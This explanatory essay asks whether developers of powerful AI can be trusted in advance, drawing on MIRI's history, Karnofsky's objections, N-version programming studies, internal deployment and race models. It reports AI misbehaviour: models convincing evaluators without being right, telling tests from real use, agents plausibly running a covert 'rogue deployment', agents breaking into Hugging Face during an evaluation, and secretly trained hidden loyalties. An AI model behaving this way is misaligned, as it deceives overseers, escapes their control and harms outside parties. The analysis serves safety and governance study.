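# Can the developers of powerful AI be trusted to build it safely before it exists?

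## What would it mean to trust a developer before the system exists?

Several companies are trying to build powerful AI, meaning AI that can match or exceed the best human experts in most fields, and so can cause harm on a global scale. Some also want to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The developer of such a system is the team or company that designs, trains and first runs it. Its decisions affect people who have no part in making them, and those people have an interest in knowing whether they can rely on the developer before the system is built.

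Suppose a company plans to start training a new system next spring. Its engineers expect the system to carry out long projects on its own, write software better than any person and help design its successor. If its aims turn out to be wrong, it might hide this, copy itself to other computers or block attempts to shut it down, and nobody could then recall it like a faulty car. A government that wants a say has to form its view before spring, when there is no system to test. It needs advance assurance, meaning evidence or a binding arrangement, available before the system exists, that the system will be safe or that nobody will build it.

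The gravest worry is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives extinction as the obvious example and a permanent dystopia as another, since humanity could not recover from either. Misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, could lead to such an outcome, but experts disagree about how likely this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes scenarios in which an AI system escapes everyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts it cites find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour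 in time. Even with this dispute unsettled, a modest chance of an irreversible outcome is reason to ask whether developers can be trusted before they build the system, because trial and error could reveal the answer too late.

### Competence, aims and the willingness to stop

To trust a developer is to believe one or more of three things about it: that it is competent to make the system safe, that it wants what is good for others as well as for itself, and that it is willing to stop if it cannot make the system safe.

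Suppose the company's planned system could do the work of its own research staff. The directors may be public-spirited and ready to halt at the first warning, but their good character won't make up for a failure of competence, such as a training mistake that produces no warning. Or the engineers may succeed in building a system that does exactly what its owners ask, and the owners may use it to put themselves beyond the reach of courts and elections. Or a company with good intentions, whose engineers could make the system safe given another year, may be unwilling to stop and go ahead without the missing work because its money will run out in six months and a rival is close behind.

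The sources of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues list fit this division fairly well. Organisational risks and "rogue AIs" are mainly matters of competence, since the first are accidents like those at Chernobyl and on the space shuttle Challenger, and the second are systems that people fail to control. Malicious use is a matter of aims. The AI race puts pressure on developers' willingness to stop, because competition drives companies to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's interest.

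A developer can have some of these qualities without the others, but they also affect one another. A team can stop only for a danger it has noticed, so its promise to stop is no more reliable than its tests for danger. Good aims can even make a careful team less willing to stop, if it convinces itself that the world is safer with it in the lead.

### Safety as a founding aim

Several organisations in this field began with a public statement of their aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on US tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the term, from about 2001 to 2013, for superhuman AI designed to be reliably good for humanity. *From Turing's Speculations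 to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) also describes the institute's mission as building safe advanced AI. However, the institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, now says that its founders originally wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such a system might not share human values. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit company. Its founders wanted to benefit humanity as a whole without having to earn a financial return, and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that "we aren't confident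 it will go well".

Statements like these are evidence only of an organization's aims at the time. MIRI's aims changed within three years of its founding and have since changed again. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match human values. None of the founding statements is evidence of whether the engineers would know how to make a system safe. OpenAI's phrase "possible safely" suggests a limit but doesn't specify it.

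### Why a design does not settle behaviour

An outsider cannot work out how a current AI model will behave from its plans, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. This makes the developer's competence harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers choose a network structure, a body of data and a mathematical objective, and an automatic procedure then trains the network. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake on an example, the procedure adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance.

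Developers first pre-train a language model, mainly by having it predict the next word of a text. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, which may involve rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, as in mathematics. Finally, they add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it act on a computer.

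The engineers can therefore know every step of the training and still not know what it will produce. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can become misaligned. First, the developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Second, the model may generalise wrongly from its training even if the reward is correct. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. More tests on the training levels could not have revealed this problem, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the location behave identically there.

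Even a finished model is hard to inspect. A large model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability standard. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Testing has also become less dependable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

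People in the field saw part of this difficulty before today's kind of model existed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion between Yudkowsky, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser and three outside critics, among them Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Muehlhauser guessed that the quickest route to general AI would be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, very unlike a system engineers had designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky argued that 10,000 successful trials in simulation are weak evidence of how the first trial in the real world will go, because the real case does not come from the same distribution. He would trust a statistical estimate if the next draw came from the same barrel as the last thousand.

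The critics doubted that safety had to come first in everything. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody fully understood the inner workings of some of its parts, such as a vision system. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a sliding scale on which more technical work on safety lets developers add it later in the process. The disagreement was partly about timing, which also matters to an outsider deciding when to ask for assurance.

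### Five points at which to ask

An outsider could ask for assurance at any of five points, and would find something different to examine at each.

| Point | What exists to examine | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before research | The team, its record, its stated aims and its arguments | A worked-out design |
| Before a training run | The planned data, objective and computing power; results from earlier models; forecasts | The model itself |
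| During training | Unfinished versions of the model, and tests of them | The finished model's behaviour |
| Before use inside the company | The trained model and its test results | Experience of the model doing real work with real access |
| Before release | The complete product, its safeguards and any record of internal use | Experience with outside users |

The evidence gets better towards the bottom of the table, but refusal gets harder. If a company is refused before a training run, it loses a plan, but afterwards it may lose the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues say it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. Refusing at that stage also leaves some of the danger in place. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that a company can end the risk from public access by withdrawing the model, but the trained model remains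 worth stealing even if the company never runs it again.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on the last row of the table. Many company safety policies and much of the work of outside evaluators, including METR, focused on testing models before release. That approach suits cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while the company is still keeping it secret. Thieves may steal it, or employees may misuse it. METR also doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a model. The model may itself pursue unintended aims, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control.

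Companies first use their most capable systems internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect companies to apply their best systems to AI research itself, because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour, and they warn that a misaligned system could use such a position to gather resources unnoticed. They also expect that some systems may never be released. Those systems would never undergo a check that takes place only before release.

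METR notes that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work. Existing AI law may also apply earlier than it seems to. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

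METR would keep tests before release, which can still prevent a good deal of misuse by outsiders. It also asks developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, to forecast what future models will be able to do, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. The last two requests are the most useful to an outsider who must decide before training whether to trust a developer, but they are also the hardest to meet, because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave.

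### Inside the companies in 2026

Much of this was a forecast when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. That figure does not show who decides what to build, but it means that a model's mistakes or misaligned aims could now enter the tools that produce the next model.

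AI's general abilities have also improved quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On its website, METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", a combination that makes it harder to base assurance on measurement.

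Outsiders have been able to see some of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tests are supposed to provide assurance about safety, but this one harmed an outside party.

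## Why might a team that wants safe AI be a danger itself?

Yudkowsky drew up his first plans for a superhuman AI in the 1990s, before he began to worry about its values. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 ideas would have done, as far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. His *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes that discovery and explains why it took him about six years.

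He was nowhere near having code to run. He did not accept this as an excuse, because he had "proposed and intended" to build the system. He blamed part of the delay on status, because researchers in the field respected people who were writing code or who said they would start as soon as they had the money. Someone who admitted to not being ready lost that respect and had no other recognised role. He had also never really believed that he could fail. By 2001 he accepted that making AI friendly was a problem, yet he carried on, like a teenager who knows that cars crash but still doesn't wear a seat belt. In arguing for going ahead, he even acknowledged the risk of a fundamental mistake and gave reasons for tolerating it.

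He concluded from this that he should "halt, melt, and catch fire", which means to stop work, admit to not yet knowing how to do it, and go no further until certain that it is safe. He also stopped comparing himself with his rivals, because a project can be the best of all the candidates and still not be good enough to avoid disaster.

This is one man's account, written six years afterwards, of plans that never became a program, so we can't tell from it what they would have done. It is better evidence that an intelligent person with good intentions can hold on to a dangerous plan for years while believing he has allowed for the danger. The rule also has a weakness for anyone relying on a developer's promise to follow it, because the developer may not see the danger. Yudkowsky stopped only once he had seen the flaw, and until then he would have sincerely reported that his plan was safe.

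### The 90 per cent objection

By 2012 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, hoped to develop a theory that would make the first superhuman AI friendly. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to it. His first objection was a thought experiment in which the Institute has built a vastly superhuman AI and has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the AI's goals are friendly. After 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument, the Institute switches the AI on. Karnofsky put the chance of an outcome as bad as one from an unfriendly AI at more than 90%.

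Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for the figure, but he could name many places where an error might hide. The proof might be wrong, as still happens in cryptography. The formal definition of safety might fail to express what the programmers meant. What they meant might itself be catastrophic in a way they had not foreseen. Or the goals might be fine but the AI's model of the world flawed, in a way that shows only after the AI has changed much of the world. He expected that there were further failures he hadn't thought of. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these places would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe. He called the plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and his doubts rested on a general view that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

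A simple calculation, which is not Karnofsky's, makes a 90% chance of failure seem less extreme. It assumes that a team must avoid five independent errors, the four above plus the unknown ones counted together as a fifth. If the team has an 80% chance of avoiding each, it has a 33% chance of avoiding all five. Karnofsky's 10% chance of success corresponds to about 63% for each. A 99% chance of success would require 99.8% for each.

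The Institute conceded a lot. Muehlhauser, then its executive director, was glad that Karnofsky agreed Friendly AI was very hard, and added difficulties of his own. An AI's values might change for the worse when its understanding of the world changes, or the most careful researchers humanity can produce might not be clever enough. He said the Institute had only ever claimed to reduce the risk. One commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012), an online discussion of the argument, went further, saying that a dedicated team might get it wrong but that not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain.

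Yudkowsky challenged the number. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and he saw no reason why proving the right thing should be beyond human ability. He asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that all those intelligent checkers would miss. He also denied that anyone at the Institute regarded a proof as a guarantee. He thought a proof that an AI keeps its goals while rewriting itself would mean that the design might work, but that disaster was certain without any proofs. Safety would depend mostly on choosing the right thing to prove.

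If somebody is going to build superhuman AI anyway, the argument that trying beats not trying may be a good reason to fund the Institute, but it is not a reason to let the Institute switch its system on. Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky could not have derived 90% from anything. But the people who would have to live with the result don't need a figure that high to refuse. A one in ten chance of catastrophe would be reason enough, and nobody at the Institute argued that the risk was lower than that.

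Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, as a route planner does, while an agent also carries it out. He thought the Institute increased the risk by encouraging people to think about agents. Yudkowsky answered that a planner clever enough to be useful would have its own risks. For example, people could not check most of its advice, and if it chose explanations for their effect on users, it would already be acting on them. He wanted the same specialists on the team whether it built tools or agents. The companies have since built many agents, including those METR found working inside the companies in 2026, so a developer can no longer point to tools as the normal form of AI.

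Some participants in the discussion of Karnofsky's objection suggested that a failed attempt at Friendly AI could be worse than no attempt. An AI with goals unrelated to people might kill everyone, but an AI built around human welfare, with one error, might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One participant thought that the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to aim for a friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong". Another pointed out that a team aiming at friendliness would try to make the AI's goals stable, which would also make a mistake in them harder to correct. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how likely such an error is, and other participants doubted that careful teams made it more likely. Only a well-meaning team runs this risk, because a careless one would not have put human welfare into the AI's goals.

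### Does a better team make a safer one?

Wei Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, questioned whether hiring better people would resolve these worries in an exchange with Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked for the Institute. Wei Dai sketched a chart of how a team's ability affects the probabilities of three outcomes: the team builds safe AI, unsafe AI, or nothing. A weak team almost always builds nothing. As ability rises, the team becomes more likely to build something, but at first most of what it could build is unsafe, since making an AI work is easier than making it work safely. Safe AI becomes the most likely result only at very high ability. The probability of unsafe AI therefore rises to a peak and then falls as ability increases.

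Wei Dai meant the chart to show the shapes of the curves and gave no estimates. The numbers in the table below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Invented team | Safe AI | Unsafe AI | Nothing built | Unsafe AI, if the team can stop | Nothing built, if the team can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 3% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Strong | 10% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Very strong | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

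On these figures, a donor who turns the weak team into the strong one raises the chance of unsafe AI from 3% to 60%. More talent increases the risk here until the team has a great deal of it. The strong team also looks much more trustworthy because it has better publications and a working prototype, so an outsider who judges by competence alone would pick the more dangerous team.

The last two columns of the table illustrate Shulman's reply. He said that one of the main purposes of a small Friendly AI team was to have people who could actually abandon a design they could not show to be safe, or in Yudkowsky's phrase, "halt, melt, and catch fire". If that works, much of the probability moves from "unsafe" to "nothing". The columns assume that each team recognises and drops two thirds of the unsafe designs it would otherwise have built. The strong team's chance of building unsafe AI then falls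 from 60% to 20%, but it is still twice as likely to build unsafe AI as safe AI. The very strong team's odds of building safe rather than unsafe AI improve from 2:1 to 6:1.

Shulman called the ability to notice bad designs a separate target in building the team, not a guarantee. The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that this ability is unrelated to whatever made the designs bad. A team that misunderstands what safety requires will build the wrong thing and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding. If the strong team recognised only one unsafe design in ten, its chance of building unsafe AI would still be 54%.

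Another participant in the exchange was more confident. He thought a team of people like himself would be very unlikely to produce unsafe AI, because he could tell when he understood something and when he did not. He believed the danger peaks lower on the scale, among people who can't reliably disbelieve wrong ideas. He may have been right about himself, but Yudkowsky could have said much the same before 2002, and an outsider can't use a sincere statement of this kind to tell the two cases apart. He also conceded that the quality he described seems harder to test for than ability.

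### Keeping a team willing to give up

Wei Dai argued in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012) that even investigating whether to build Friendly AI is risky if the investigators are less than fully rational. Dai was replying to the Institute's supporters, who reasonably held that a team should investigate before deciding, because even if building Friendly AI looked too dangerous at the time, further study might change that estimate.

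The post describes several ways this could go wrong. The team may be overconfident and overestimate how feasible and safe its design is. After years of developing theory, it may fall for the sunk cost fallacy and carry on. Its members may grow attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers, which they would lose by concluding that nobody should build the AI. Even if most of the team decides to give up, those who disagree may leave, start their own project and take the dangerous knowledge with them. Wei Dai later added a milder version, in which people join to work on safety, become interested in a question about making AI more capable, and switch to working on that.

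Staff who leave an AI company take their knowledge with them, whatever their reasons for leaving. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which became a second leading developer with safety as a stated aim.

One remedy proposed in the thread was a separate feasibility team, whose members would not build the system and so would have no job to protect. Another was to employ testers solely to find fault, as on a NASA software project where the testers have a half-hostile relationship with the engineers. In a variation, one group would try to prove that a design is feasible and another would try to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway through. Wei Dai liked the way cryptographers choose public standards, where dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in.

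These proposals address different faults. A feasibility team addresses attachment to the role, but its members may be just as overconfident as the builders. Hostile testers help against overconfidence if someone with power over the project listens to them. None of the remedies stops a dissenter from leaving, and public competition makes that problem worse because it gives everyone the designs. Another participant pointed out that average rationality may be the wrong measure. A researcher who reasons perfectly 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier, slightly less rational colleague.

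### Would separate checkers make separate mistakes?

The remedies all depend on people catching one another's errors. One participant in the thread compared this with proofreading, where a publisher gives the same book to two readers and uses their results to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors, so the publisher guesses that the second reader catches about half of all errors. If 15 is about half, the book has about 30 errors, and since the two readers found 25 between them, about 5 remain. The method works only if the readers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, their lists will agree closely and the publisher will conclude that the book is nearly free of errors.

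Engineers once made a similar bet with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote can be far more reliable than any single program. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The experimenters compared the answers with those of an extra, heavily tested program.

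Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the tests right. Knight and Leveson then calculated how often two or more programs should have failed on the same test if their failures were unrelated. They used each program's success rate to find the probability that no more than one would fail, and subtracted it from one. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which reworks the data, this gives about 127 shared failures in a million tests, but the programs produced 1,255.

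In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs and the one from Irvine on 936. If those failures were unrelated, the two should have failed together less than once in the whole experiment. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs where the Virginia program failed. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, and neither did experience, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others shared. About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs, because the students found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but false on a computer that rounds its numbers. Overconfidence does not explain the mistakes, since most of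 the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had guessed.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The main finding held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used coding agents from five vendors to produce 69 programs from the 1986 specification, in three programming languages. The programs in Pascal, the language of the original study, had 426 shared failures, where 6 would be expected if they failed independently. The Python programs had 424, where 57 would be expected. A developer who hopes to replace a panel of human reviewers with AI models from different companies should therefore expect the models to miss some of the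 same problems.

Karnofsky's 100 checkers therefore offer less protection than their number suggests. If each had a one in ten chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all of them missed it would be negligible. But if there is a 5% chance that the flaw lies in something the whole field misunderstands, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, even with another thousand checkers from the same field.

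Extra checkers can still be useful. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version systems could still work, though less well than if failures were independent. In their own data, no input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all one million tests. Les Hatton, a software researcher, later argued that several average versions are still more reliable than one very good one, even though their errors are related. Safety reviewers may also need less agreement than voting programs, because one person who finds a real flaw can be enough if the team is prepared to listen.

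However, the comparison probably makes AI safety look easier than it is. The students had a specification whose ambiguities had been removed in an earlier experiment, and a trusted program could mark their answers. A Friendly AI team has to write the specification itself. All its checkers would work from the same definition of "safe", and if that definition is wrong, they could all correctly confirm that an unsafe design meets it.

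Wei Dai observed that every reasonable remedy in the thread at least doubles the resources a project needs, or multiplies them several times, and slows the careful team down relative to people who don't care about safety. Wei Dai concluded that work on building Friendly AI did little good compared with the harm of making powerful AI arrive sooner. Asked in 2013 to answer the question about sanity himself, Muehlhauser said that he had nothing special to add and that the Institute was still years away from recruiting such a team. But he asked whether people wouldn't rather have an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it than one with 40. He is right if partial effort makes an AI partly safe. But if a nearly friendly AI is as deadly as one that nobody tried to make friendly, the extra 80 points add no safety, and the work may have hastened the danger.

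### When the system does what its builders want

Even a team that makes no mistakes could be a danger if it tells its system to serve the team alone. Muehlhauser listed this among the Institute's difficulties, asking whether any humans are altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI when they could build one that would make them "king of the universe".

In a 2010 online discussion about whether anyone needed to supervise the Institute, one participant argued that selfishness was not much of a problem with Friendly AI. A superhuman AI that treated everybody equally would already give its creator nearly everything a person could want. Adding a goal that favoured the creator would bring little extra benefit, and someone might discover it or it might introduce a bug. The participant concluded that even a purely selfish creator should build an AI that is good for everyone.

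The argument works best for things that an AI could supply without limit, such as health, comfort and long life. It works poorly for power, because one person can have more only if others have less. It also assumes that the creator thinks clearly about bugs, which the biases described above make doubtful. The same participant was torn about outside inspection, wanting many qualified people to look for errors but expecting spies and ill-informed meddlers to arrive once word got out that a powerful AI was nearly finished. On balance, secrecy seemed safer to the participant. Even a sincere team that accepts this reasoning will keep out the people who might discover that the reasoning is wrong, or that one of the team's members is less sincere than the rest.

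In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to seize a country has until now needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. AI that can do their work removes this check. The leader of a company or government could replace staff who have consciences and legal duties with AI systems that obey only that leader.

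Someone inside a developer could also secretly train a system to advance that person's interests while appearing to behave normally. If AI then does most of the work of designing its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and armed forces and ministries that later buy those systems would be using AI loyal to that person. A small group might not need disloyal systems if it alone had access to the most capable ones. It could put huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, cyberattacks or new weapons before anyone else had anything comparable. The report's remedies include rules on how insiders may use such systems, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several separate bodies so that no single group holds the advantage.

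No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the report is a forecast based on argument. The mechanisms it describes still show why technical success can't settle whether to trust a developer, because a secret loyalty helps a plotter only if the engineers are good at making AI do what they intend. One reader of the report remarked that if an AI took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed over the power, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The same reader thought that the risks of a coup and of misaligned AI increase each other. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it to seize power and can't easily have people supervise it, which gives a misaligned system an excellent chance to keep the power for itself.

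Some of OpenAI's founders feared one another for this reason, according to emails made public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, brought against the company. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit arm. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. They all worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's rival laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Sutskever pointed out that the proposed structure would let Musk become that dictator if he chose to. He also told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation.

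Musk had told the others that he did not want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever replied that Musk's conduct in the negotiation had shown them otherwise. The exchange suggests that a declared aim counted for little, even among people who had worked together for almost two years. The emails are poor evidence of what Musk or Altman would have done with such a system, because the writers were bargaining over their own positions.

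## Does competition push careful developers into taking more risk?

A developer that distrusts its rivals has a reason to finish before them, and skipping some safety work may help it do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. No team in the model wants a disaster, but each takes risks it would not take without competitors.

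### A race in which safety costs speed

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's level of safety; otherwise it causes a disaster.

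A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill and one can overtake another by dropping a few precautions.

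Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level, s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at s = 1 if µ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

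With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams started at complete safety, each would gain ε by cutting safety by a small amount ε and lose only ε/2, so neither would stay there. A third team raises the risk to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams. If a team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams skimp more on safety. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second-place team, so with a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e. In both cases, s is capped at 1. The table applies the formulas to a few cases.

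| Teams | µ | e | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams nearly always raises it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. With many teams, the winner is then probably a highly skilled one with little need to cut corners. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, teams also choose only once and cannot make agreements, which matters for the finding about information.

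### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry shifts resources towards speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

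*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar argument from the theory of investment. A firm facing an irreversible decision normally waits longer if a mistake would do more damage. But if a catastrophe would hurt the firm that waits as much as the firm that acts, a worse catastrophe gives neither firm more reason to wait, because the harm cancels out when a firm compares waiting with acting.

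The cancellation holds only if waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms that care only about profit can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction, g, of full speed. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, so a leader that pauses protects both firms. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β.

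The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety. Both firms would prefer to keep pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, so it needs confidence that the rival will slow down too.

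*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how racing could raise the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three labs work through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When the labs race, they spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

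Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raised the share of computing power each lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the share used for research rose from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%.

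People can also base their choices on what a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players facing 90% were more careful than those facing 60%, and whether people who generally avoid risk played more safely. They found neither effect among 338 participants.

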